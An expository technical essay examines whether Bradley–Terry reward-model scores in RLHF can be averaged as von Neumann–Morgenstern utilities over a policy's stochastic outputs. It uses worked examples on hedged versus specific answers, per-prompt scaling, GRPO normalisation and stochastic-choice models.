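# Whether Bradley–Terry scores can serve as expected-utility values over stochastic outputs

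## Comparison scores, expected reward and utility over gambles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs, where an output is any finished text or course of action the model produces. Raters read two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices so that it can score any output for any prompt. They then adjust the language model until its outputs score highly on average.

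The scores usually come from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Averaging the scores treats them as utilities in the sense used in decision theory, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 what kind of number a person can average to choose between gambles. Raters who compare finished outputs never choose between gambles, so it is not obvious that a Bradley–Terry score can serve as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

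### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its worth w. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two worths:

P(A preferred to B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

The odds in favour of A are then w(A)/w(B), so an item with three times the worth of its rival wins three comparisons for each one it loses. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. Write s = ln w for the Bradley–Terry score, and the log-odds of preferring A to B equal s(A) − s(B). Equivalently,

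P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives both forms of the Bradley–Terry model. Reward models use the scores, which can be any real number.

Suppose a user asks a factual question, and take three possible outputs: a wrong answer W, a hedged answer H that is true but vague, and a correct specific answer C. Raters prefer H to W in 90% of comparisons and C to H in 75%. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. With the worth of W set at 1, everything else follows:

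| Output | Worth | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W, wrong | 1 | 0 |
| H, hedged | 9 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| C, correct and specific | 27 | ln 27 ≈ 3.30 |

The model also implies that C should beat W, a pair nobody has compared yet, at odds of 27 to 1, or in about 96.4% of comparisons. Real raters might well pick the correct answer over the wrong one more often than that, and then no set of worths would fit all three pairs exactly. The example assumes that the model fits.

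Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that explains why raters might disagree even if C is better than H, and that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each output has a fixed score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each output's score and picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of raters who pick A is exactly σ(s(A) − s(B)). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues add that the randomness could equally lie in the comparison itself, with no rater bias. In both cases, the gap of 2.20 between H and W measures how rarely noise reverses the judgement that H is better.

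### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. For every comparison in the data, training lowers the loss

−ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

If H scores 2.20 above W, a rater who picks H adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a rater who picks W adds about 2.30. If 90% of raters pick H, the average loss is smallest when σ(s(H) − s(W)) = 0.9, so the gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.20. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

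Real data sets have far fewer comparisons per output than the example. Sun and colleagues point out that an output normally appears in only one comparison, whereas the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranked 130 language models on more than 1.7 million. A reward model therefore has to estimate the 90% from how raters judged other, similar pairs. Its estimate can be wrong, and there is a large literature on the consequences. The running example assumes that the scores match the raters' frequencies perfectly, so any remaining difficulty comes from what the scores mean, not from errors in estimating them.

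Even a perfect fit determines the scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all three scores changes none of the differences between them, so the predicted frequencies stay the same. Since raters compare outputs for the same prompt, the data allow a separate constant for each prompt, and we can't tell from the scores whether an answer scoring 3 on one question is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public preference data sets. On average, the outputs that raters had rejected in Arena Human Preference scored 12.08, while those that raters had chosen in HH-RLHF scored −4.23. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the data sets on these figures, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across them.

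The comparisons do determine the gaps between scores within a prompt, as long as a score difference means the log-odds of being preferred. Doubling all the scores in the example would put H ahead of W by 4.39, and the model would then predict that H wins 98.8% of comparisons instead of 90%.

### How common these scores are

Bradley–Terry reward models were still the usual choice in 2026. Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models relies on them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the pairwise Bradley–Terry formulation dominant in current practice. Both claims are practitioners' judgements rather than counts, but large-scale use at Meta supports them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, a Bradley–Terry model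 was trained on the rankings, and its scores guided the reinforcement learning.

The main alternative to a reward model that returns a bare score is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement. *CDRRM* (2026) describes the field as having shifted toward generative reward models, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used one for tasks whose answers no program can check. That model compares each response with a fixed reference response and returns its confidence that the response wins, which is a probability rather than a log-odds score. Lambert thinks generative reward models tend to do worse than the established kind on tests of reward models.

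Preference scores are also only one source of reward. In the Amazon recipe, seven stages come before RLHF, and the reinforcement learning stages among them use rewards from sources such as verifiers, code execution and automated judges. Chang and colleagues maximize a reward model's raw score, minus a penalty for overlong responses, only in the eighth and last stage. That stage is meant for open-ended quality, where there is no right answer to check.

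### The policy as a lottery

A language model samples its text, so the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. Decision theorists would call each distribution a lottery, or gamble. A sure outcome is an option whose result is fixed and known to the person choosing.

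Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[s(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an output that the policy samples for it, and E is the average over both. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β weights the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref and a smaller one lets it move further away to increase the score.

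Suppose the reference policy answers the factual question with W 30% of the time, H 50% and C 20%. Its average score is 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.2 × 3.30, or 1.76. A policy that shifts 20 points of probability from W to C answers with W 10% of the time, H 50% and C 40%, and its average score is 2.42. The divergence between the two policies is about 0.17, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.02, much smaller than the 0.66 gain in average score.

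The scores' lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect how policies rank by average score, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts every policy's average by the same amount.

Spacing is harder to dismiss, though in one situation it makes no difference. If training could set the distribution for this one question freely and without a penalty, it would put all the probability on C, and any scores that ranked C first would lead to the same result. Sun and colleagues argue along these lines that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since its purpose is to identify good responses. That is correct for picking the best of several finished outputs. But one network has to answer a great many questions, and for some of them it does not hold the fact. It can then hedge, or it can commit itself to a specific answer that turns out to be C with some probability and W otherwise.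 Which of these has the higher average depends on how far H lies above W compared with C. (The KL penalty brings spacing in as well, because under it the best policy stays random, in proportions that depend on the score gaps.)

### Utility over gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which it is legitimate to rank lotteries by the average of some number attached to their outcomes. The axioms apply to a person's preferences between lotteries.

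Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N. Continuity requires that if C is better than H and H is better than W, some gamble between C and W is exactly as good as H for sure. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is ever worth taking. Independence requires that a part shared by two lotteries not affect which one the person prefers. If the person prefers L to M, they must also prefer a coin flip between L and any third lottery N to a coin flip between M and N, and likewise for any other odds. People most famously violate this axiom in experiments, and most rival theories of choice under risk weaken or drop it.

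If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected u. This function is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

The proof shows how to measure utility with a procedure called the standard gamble. A person chooses between H for sure and a gamble that yields C with probability p and W otherwise. They prefer the gamble at p = 1 and H at p = 0, so by continuity they are indifferent at some value of p in between. If u(W) = 0 and u(C) = 1, then u(H) is that value of p. Someone who badly wants to avoid wrong answers might not accept the gamble until p reaches 0.9, while someone with little use for a vague answer might accept it at p = 0.4. Both rank C above H and H above W, but they differ in risk attitude, that is, in which gambles they accept in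 place of a sure outcome.

Averaging utilities works because of the independence axiom. The cautious person with u(H) = 0.9 is indifferent between H and a gamble with a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of W. If a policy produces 10% W, 50% H and 40% C, independence means that replacing H with this gamble makes the lottery no better or worse for this person. The lottery then gives C with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 and W otherwise, and 0.85 is also its expected utility. Any lottery over the three outcomes reduces in the same way to a single chance of C, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

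The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theorem, the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. One may multiply u by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and do nothing else. Squaring it, for instance, would keep the order of the outcomes but move H from 0.9 to 0.81, which describes a person who takes gambles that the original person refuses. What survives every permitted change is the ratio

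(u(H) − u(W)) / (u(C) − u(W))

and this ratio is simply the p of the standard gamble.

### May the scores be averaged?

The link between this theorem and reward models is familiar in the field. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a scalar reward, but objects that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change while people label, depend on framing, and can be cyclic. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert similarly grants that the theorem in theory lets designers construct reward functions, but doubts its assumptions in practice.

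Those doubts are about whether raters have a vNM utility at all, but a separate problem remains even for a rater who always meets all four axioms. The theorem guarantees that this rater has some utility function u, but not that u is the score a reward model fits to comparisons. The term "utility" is also used inconsistently. Sun and colleagues use it for the worth, whose logarithm is the score, whereas the *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the score itself a preference or utility signal.

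In the running example, averaging the scores assumes that the person is indifferent at p = 2.20/3.30, or two thirds. Averaging the worths, which describe the same comparisons equally well, assumes indifference at 8/26, about 31%. The cautious person said 90%. For that person, H every time (0.90) is better than the policy with 10% wrong answers (0.85), but the policy has the higher average score (2.42 against 2.20), so training would move toward it. The raters' 90% and 75% are how often people preferred one finished answer to another. Averaging the scores is valid only if those frequencies also determine the p at which the same people would trade a hedged answer for a gamble on a correct one.

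## What maximizing expected reward assumes about a score

In the running example, one person chose between answers to one question. Training needs more than that, because its objective ranks whole policies, each of which answers every prompt. Leave the KL penalty aside for now and let every prompt come up equally often. The objective then gives a policy π the value

U(π) = Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y)

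where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y, and r(x, y) is the reward for that output.

The rewards are fixed numbers, so U is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a developer has two policies and tosses a fair coin before each answer to decide which one writes it. The value of this mixture is exactly halfway between the values of the two policies. If the coin instead picks the first policy 70% of the time, the mixture's value is 70% of the way from the second policy's value to the first's.

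### The axioms, applied to policies

Because of this linearity, ranking policies by expected reward imposes all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on preferences between policies. Completeness and transitivity hold because U gives every policy a number. Continuity holds because changing the coin's bias moves the mixture's value linearly from the worse policy's value to the better one's, through every value in between. Independence holds because mixing two policies with the same third policy adds the same amount to both values and shrinks the difference between them without changing its sign.

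A developer might reasonably reject the independence assumption. Suppose users ask for a name for a cat, and two names are equally good. A developer who wants variety prefers a policy that offers each name half the time to one that always offers the same name. Independence rules out this preference, since anyone indifferent between two policies must also be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two. No r(x, y) can represent the preference either, because if both names receive the same reward, the mixture has the same expected reward as always offering one name.

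Developers do train for variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. One objective in the paper is average quality plus λ times the chance that two independent samples differ, a bonus of λ(1 − Σ_y π(y)²). The squared probabilities make the objective non-linear, so the best policy can be random even when one output is better than all the others. For four answers with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and with λ = 1, the paper's formula gives shares of about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, whereas maximizing average quality alone would give the first answer a 100% share.

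Transitivity can fail too. Someone who judges outputs on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give this kind of case as an example of a preference that no reward can express. They assign a margin to each pair of outcomes, and these margins can be written as differences of rewards only if the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, for any three outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that log-odds add in this way, which is how the comparison of C with W in the running example followed from the other two.

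Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, ranking policies by expected reward is a further step. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that maximizing the probability of winning a comparison and maximizing the average score can lead to different policies. In the running example, suppose one policy always hedges and another commits to a specific answer that is correct 64% of the time. The second policy wins 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 10%, or 51.6%, of comparisons against the first, but its average score is 2.11, lower than the first policy's 2.20.

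### Prompts as states of the world

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out which preferences expected reward can represent. They assume the preference relation over policies is the developer's, so they do not have to combine different people's preferences. Their Theorem A.1 states that this relation satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a reward function r(x, y) whose expected reward U(π) ranks the policies as the developer does.

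Whitfill and Slocum get the result from a theory of choice under uncertainty that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In this theory, a person chooses between acts, and an act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. For example, a bet that pays out one lottery if it rains and another if it stays dry is an act. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a policy has the same form. The prompt corresponds to the state, since the developer does not control what users ask, and the policy assigns each prompt a lottery over outputs.

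Economists who use this framework usually also assume that tastes are the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption because whether "Paris" is a good answer depends on the question, so r depends on the prompt as well as the output.

Two prompts are enough to see why the value becomes a sum. Suppose a developer could improve the answer to either prompt, and tosses a coin between improving only the first and improving only the second. Each prompt then gets its old answer half the time and its new answer half the time. A coin toss between improving both prompts and improving neither has the same result for each prompt. A policy is nothing more than one distribution per prompt, so the two mixtures are the same policy and have the same value. Linearity then gives

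U(both) + U(neither) = U(first only) + U(second only)

and the gain from improving both prompts is the sum of the two separate gains.

Expected reward cannot represent a preference for consistency between prompts. Suppose a developer mainly wants a model to give matching replies to two paraphrases of a yes-or-no question that has no settled answer. The developer prefers yes to both or no to both over yes to one and no to the other. But expected reward is a sum over prompts, and the two matching policies together use each answer once on each prompt, as do the two mismatched ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the matching policies cannot both be better than the mismatched ones.

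### One factor for every prompt

Theorem A.2 of Whitfill and Slocum settles how much freedom remains in choosing r. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all policies in the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some a > 0 and some constant b(x) for each prompt. If two value functions U₁ and U₂ rank the policies identically, some increasing function f turns each value of U₂ into the corresponding value of U₁. Both value functions are linear, so f has to map the midpoint of any two values to the midpoint of their images, and likewise for every other mixture. Only a straight line does this, and a is its slope. The slope applies to the values of whole policies, so it is the same for every prompt. Once r₂ has been multiplied by a, it can differ from r₁ at a given prompt only by an amount that is the same for all outputs. Otherwise, moving probability from one output to another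 would break the match. That amount is b(x), the same constant per prompt that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave open, so their missing zero does no harm here.

Maximizing expected reward requires a constant multiplier between score and reward, which the Bradley–Terry model may not provide. Let u(x, y) be a reward function that represents the developer's preferences between policies. A Bradley–Terry score s can replace u only if u(x, y) = a · s(x, y) + b(x), with the same a for all prompts and responses. One unit of log-odds must then be worth as much between the wrong answer and the hedged one as between the hedged answer and the correct one, and as much on a medical question as on a request for a poem.

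Whitfill and Slocum think this is unlikely, and give a thought experiment. On one prompt, the two outputs are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. On another, one output gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters choose the better output nearly every time on both prompts. If they do so in 99% of comparisons, the score gap is ln 99, or about 4.60, in both cases, so fixing the spelling mistake adds as much expected reward as replacing the dangerous advice with accurate information.

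Raters would have to choose the safe advice with extraordinary reliability for the score gap to reflect the stakes. In another illustration, Whitfill and Slocum value the correction of a critical medical error at 100 and each of two minor improvements at 0.2. As a gap in log-odds, 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the improved version, which is realistic. A gap of 100 means that raters choose the dangerous answer about once in 10⁴³ comparisons. If raters click the wrong button one time in a hundred, the gap cannot exceed 4.60, however much is at stake.

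### When order is enough

Only the order of the scores matters if the scores are known, training has no penalty, and every policy is attainable. The best policy then gives probability 1 to the highest-scoring output for each prompt, however many prompts there are, because improving the answer to one prompt doesn't worsen the answers to others.

Sun and colleagues base their case for order on settings like this one, naming sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits. A simple form of sampling-based optimization is to draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which uses only the order of the scores. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context and picks one action. Order is enough there too, as long as the learner can choose freely in every context and knows the score each action will bring.

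Sun and colleagues also recommend asking raters to compare outputs for different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so raters should mislabel fewer of them. These comparisons don't by themselves settle how to trade one prompt against another. Preferences between policies determine how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on the other, but because b(x) is free, they don't determine whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different one. A rater who has to say whether a good poem is better than a correct dosage must therefore use some other standard of quality, and the developer would still need to know how that standard relates to the trade-offs.

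### When spacing decides

The choice between hedging and committing to a specific answer is the simplest case in which spacing matters. If the specific answer would be correct half the time, committing averages 1.65 on the score scale and hedging averages 2.20, so training favours hedging. On the worth scale, committing averages 14 and hedging averages 9, so training favours committing.

A KL penalty makes the spacing of scores matter even when every result is known. Its coefficient β applies the same trade-off between score and divergence to every prompt, so the policy tends to move further on prompts with large score gaps than on prompts with small ones. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a limit on which policies are attainable. Maximizing reward minus the penalty is equivalent, for a suitable limit, to maximizing reward alone among policies within a certain distance of the original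 model. The limit covers all prompts together, so moving further on one prompt leaves less distance for the others.

Capacity is limited in any case, because one set of network parameters produces the answers to all prompts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies how this limit affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the language model itself to the comparisons. Its example has three outputs whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter θ and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities. Raising θ makes the first output more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

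If nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first output and the third, DPO raises θ to fit them. At θ = 0.5, the average true score has fallen from 1 to about 0.88. This failure occurs even with unlimited data generated by the Bradley–Terry model itself, because the policy cannot match all the score gaps and DPO most closely fits the pairs that raters compared most often. Gopalan and colleagues note that RLHF with a separate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way, since it maximizes that average. When the policy cannot match every gap, RLHF resolves the conflict according to the sizes of the gaps, so those sizes need to be accurate.

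Training algorithms can also change the relative weight of prompts as a side effect. The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction only changes b(x), but the division gives each prompt its own multiplier, which Theorem A.2 does not allow. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examines the division when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If q is the success rate on a prompt, then in large groups the division changes the objective from the average of q to the average of 2·arcsin(√q). A small gain in success rate on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time. With reward-model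 scores, the division gives every prompt's group the same standard deviation, whether the outputs differ in spelling or in safety.

Using only the order of the scores doesn't avoid the problem. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026, *GOPO*) object that reward models learn relative preferences while policy optimization relies on the magnitudes of the scores. Their method ranks the outputs sampled for a prompt and assigns them evenly spaced values from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. In tests on summarization and chat, it reached a quality comparable to GRPO's in fewer training steps. But evenly spaced values are also a scale. In a group of W, H and C, the hedged answer gets 0, halfway between the other two, as if the developer would prefer a gamble to the hedged answer whenever the chance of a correct answer was above one half. Every group also gets the same range of values, however much is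 at stake on the prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether trade-offs between prompts occur in practice by tracking the loss on each of 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. They conclude that standard training trades some prompts off against others without any data on how it should do so.

Noisy labels could produce part of the 27% without any trade-off. If 90% of raters prefer H to W, a model that learns this perfectly still does worse on an example where the rater chose W. Its loss there rises from 0.69, when it has no preference, to 2.30. In a small check for the same paper, Whitfill and Slocum's hired labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would mean about 21% of labels went against the majority. The run may have used cleaner data,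 but the 27% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of examples made worse by a trade-off with others.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum's main result, Theorem 4.1, is that no algorithm can return the most preferred attainable policy in every case if it learns only from labels marking which of two outputs is better for a prompt. The cases cover every combination of a set of attainable policies and a preference that satisfies the axioms.

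The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Suppose the first policy corrects a medical error on one prompt, the second improves the style of an answer on the other, and training can produce either policy but not one that does both. One developer values the medical correction at 100 and the better style at 0.2. Another, who sells a writing tool that almost nobody asks about medicine, values them at 0.1 and 0.2. Both prefer the corrected medical answer to the faulty one and the polished answer to the clumsy one. They also agree about every other pair of outputs for the same prompt, so their labels are identical. An algorithm given these labels returns the same policy to both developers, so one of them gets the policy they value less.

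For each prompt, the two preferences in the proof rank all lotteries over outputs the same way, as well as all pairs of finished outputs. The developers would therefore give the same answers to any standard gamble about a single prompt. Such questions can establish the spacing between outputs within each prompt, but asking more of them cannot establish how much one prompt matters relative to another. To address this, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for each improvement.

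The theorem assumes error-free labels, in which the better output always wins. This poorly describes the data behind Bradley–Terry scores. With error-free labels, the scores would not settle on finite values, because widening every gap would always reduce the loss further. Real raters disagree and make mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they do so. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard reward models learn something about preference strength in this way, since a larger difference in utility moves the choice probability closer to 0 or 1.

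Theorem 4.1 therefore does not by itself refute a method that relies on choice frequencies. But its proof extends to frequencies that are also the same for both developers. They would be the same if they depended only on how easily raters notice a medical error or a clumsy sentence, since the two developers differ only in how much they care about each.

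## What comparisons between sure outcomes reveal

If raters always picked C over H and H over W, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the three answers, and the hedged answer could lie anywhere between the other two. Real raters pick H over C in one comparison out of four and W over H in one out of ten, which suggests that H is further from W than from C. The best argument for averaging Bradley–Terry scores relies on these reversal rates.

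### What noise adds to an order

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much noisy comparisons can reveal. They study an agent that moves from state to state and receives a reward at each step. A trajectory is a whole sequence of these steps, and its return G is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For a language model, the starting state corresponds to the prompt, a trajectory to a finished output and G to the output's score. For several kinds of data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged, however much was collected.

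They model a noisy rater with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the chance of preferring trajectory y to trajectory z is

exp(c·G(y)) / (exp(c·G(y)) + exp(c·G(z)))

The positive number c sets how reliable the rater is. With c = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with G as the score.

By their Theorem 3.9, such comparisons between complete trajectories leave very little open. One can change the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. One can also apply a kind of potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the −Φ of the starting state. Since Φ must have the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount. The comparisons therefore determine every return up to one shared constant. (If raters only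 compare outputs for the same prompt, there is a separate constant for each prompt, as with reward models.)

Theorem 3.8 removes even that constant when raters also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step against an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparisons with it fix the zero point. Only the rewards for impossible steps remain undetermined.

Error-free comparisons reveal less. By Theorem 3.10, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes a ranking of trajectory fragments, and in some environments neither does any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero. In other environments, the ranking gives more information about how rewards are spaced, because returns are sums and the ranking can show whether one good step beats two mediocre ones. For complete trajectories, Theorem 3.11 establishes only a lower bound on the ambiguity.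 Rescaling and the changes in Theorem 3.9 preserve the ranking, and other changes may too. A reward model scores each output as a whole, so an error-free ranking of outputs lacks the information about spacing that sums can provide.

The last result in the series, Theorem 3.12, concerns preferences between lotteries over trajectories, for a person who ranks lotteries by expected return. These preferences determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leads one to expect. Noisy comparisons of sure outcomes determine everything that lottery preferences do, and the unit of the scale as well. (The unit is a bonus only if c is known. If it isn't, doubling every return and halving c leaves the comparisons unchanged, and the two kinds of data are equally informative.)

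On this account, a developer with enough comparisons between finished outputs could infer how the rater would choose between any two lotteries without asking about lotteries at all. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, a noisy rater is then more informative than a perfect one. They also note that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when actions have random results.

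### One function in two roles

These theorems assume that one function, G, determines how often the rater prefers one finished trajectory to another, and that the average of the same function ranks lotteries. Under that assumption, measuring G from comparisons between finished trajectories also gives the values needed to rank lotteries. Developers make the same assumption when they average Bradley–Terry scores.

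Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real raters are unlikely to match the models that learning algorithms assume. A developer can detect some mismatches from the comparisons. If the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C don't add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C, the Boltzmann formula is wrong. But a rater could follow the formula perfectly on every pair of finished outputs and still rank lotteries by some other function, and the developer would find no mismatch in the comparisons.

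The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak kept the two roles apart. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, first define a utility function purely by choice frequencies. Where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b, u is a utility function if

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

They show that if the set of options is rich enough and the frequencies meet certain conditions, such a function exists and is unique up to a linear transformation. This result doesn't require wagers, so comparisons between sure outcomes can yield a scale on which differences are meaningful.

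Davidson and Marschak give a second, more demanding definition for wagers, in which the function must also assign to an even-chance wager between a and b the average of u(a) and u(b). They regard this as a further hypothesis about the person, to be tested with choices that include wagers. Their test uses stochastic midpoints, which are options halfway between two others in choice frequency. The separate definition is necessary because choice frequencies and lottery preferences can each determine a scale up to a positive affine transformation, but the two scales may not be affine transformations of each other.

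### Two raters who agree on every finished output

Suppose Rater A and Rater B both compare finished outputs exactly as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. Let E_L be the average over a lottery L.

Rater A follows strong expected utility, in which choice probability depends on the difference between two options' expected utilities. A's utility is the score s itself, so A chooses L over M with probability

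σ(E_L[s] − E_M[s])

Rater B follows strict expected utility, in which choice probability is proportional to expected utility. B's utility is the worth w = exp(s), so B chooses L over M with probability

E_L[w] / (E_L[w] + E_M[w])

When both options are sure outcomes, neither rater has anything to average. Rater A prefers output y to output z with probability σ(s(y) − s(z)), and Rater B does so with probability exp(s(y)) / (exp(s(y)) + exp(s(z))), which is the same number. Both choose H over W 90% of the time and C over H 75% of the time, and they match on every other scored pair, so no number of comparisons between sure outcomes can distinguish them. A preference for simpler models can't distinguish them either, because each model has only one number per output to adjust.

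Both raters now choose between H for sure and a gamble with an even chance of C or W. The gamble's average score is 1.65, against 2.20 for H, so A chooses the gamble with probability σ(−0.55), or 37%. Its average worth is 14, against 9 for H, so B chooses the gamble with probability 14/23, or 61%.

Both raters are rational in the sense that their preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms. Here, a rater prefers one lottery to another if they choose it more than half the time, which the economist John Dagsvik calls preference "in the aggregate sense." A's vNM utility is the score s and B's is the worth w, so averaging scores ranks policies correctly for A, and averaging worths ranks them correctly for B.

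Rater B's reliability depends on the ratio of the two utilities. On B's scale, the ratio is 9 to 1 between H and W and 3 to 1 between C and H, so B chooses correctly more often between W and H, even though their utilities differ by only 8 and those of H and C differ by 18. B might still look contrived, because it seems natural that a larger difference in utility should make a choice more reliable, and *ResponseRank* relied on this idea in arguing that reward models learn preference strength. But many judgements of magnitude work roughly as B's do. People can easily tell a one-kilogram weight from a two-kilogram weight by hand, and have more trouble with twenty and twenty-two kilograms, although the second difference is twice as large.

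### Any increasing function will do

The two raters belong to a much larger family. Dagsvik (2005), in *Choice under Uncertainty and Bounded Rationality*, studies models in which the probability of choosing L over M has the form

σ(h(E_L[u]) − h(E_M[u]))

Here u is a vNM utility and h is any increasing function. (His most general version also allows other curves in place of σ.) Rater A has h(v) = v and Rater B has h(v) = ln v.

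For a sure output y, the expected utility is u(y), so the model fits the comparisons whenever h(u(y)) = s(y). For any increasing function g, setting u = g(s) and h = g⁻¹ meets this condition, so the model predicts the same frequencies as Bradley–Terry. On lotteries, h and g don't cancel, because the utilities are averaged after g is applied and before h is.

Five choices of g give five raters who produce identical data on finished outputs:

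| vNM utility | How often the rater takes an even chance of C or W over H | Chance of C above which the rater prefers the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 68% | 11% |
| w (Rater B) | 61% | 31% |
| √w | 52% | 48% |
| ln w = s (Rater A) | 37% | 67% |
| −1/w | 18% | 92% |

The last rater is close to the cautious person in the running example, who wanted a 90% chance of a correct answer before giving up the hedged one. The raters' comparisons are therefore compatible with both that person's risk attitude and the attitude of someone who would accept eight wrong answers for each correct one.

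In Dagsvik's description, such a rater works out h(E_L[u]) for each lottery, adds a random error and picks the lottery with the higher total. This resembles the account of Sun and colleagues, in which each rater adds a bias to each output's score. Rater A adds the error to an average of scores, while Rater B adds it to the logarithm of an average of worths. An account of noise in judgements about finished outputs doesn't establish which of these happens when raters compare lotteries.

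Dagsvik allows the probabilities in these models to be read as shares of a large population whose members all face the same choice, as well as one person's choice probabilities. The population reading is closer to preference data, which usually pool the judgements of many raters. The counterexample works in the same way for two populations, where 37% of one and 61% of the other take the gamble.

Comparisons between sure outcomes put some limits on choices between lotteries. Whatever g is, raters in this family value the gamble between C and W more than W for sure and less than C for sure. They choose W over H 10% of the time and C over H 75% of the time, so they must choose the gamble over H at a rate strictly between 10% and 75%. Every rate in that range is possible for some g.

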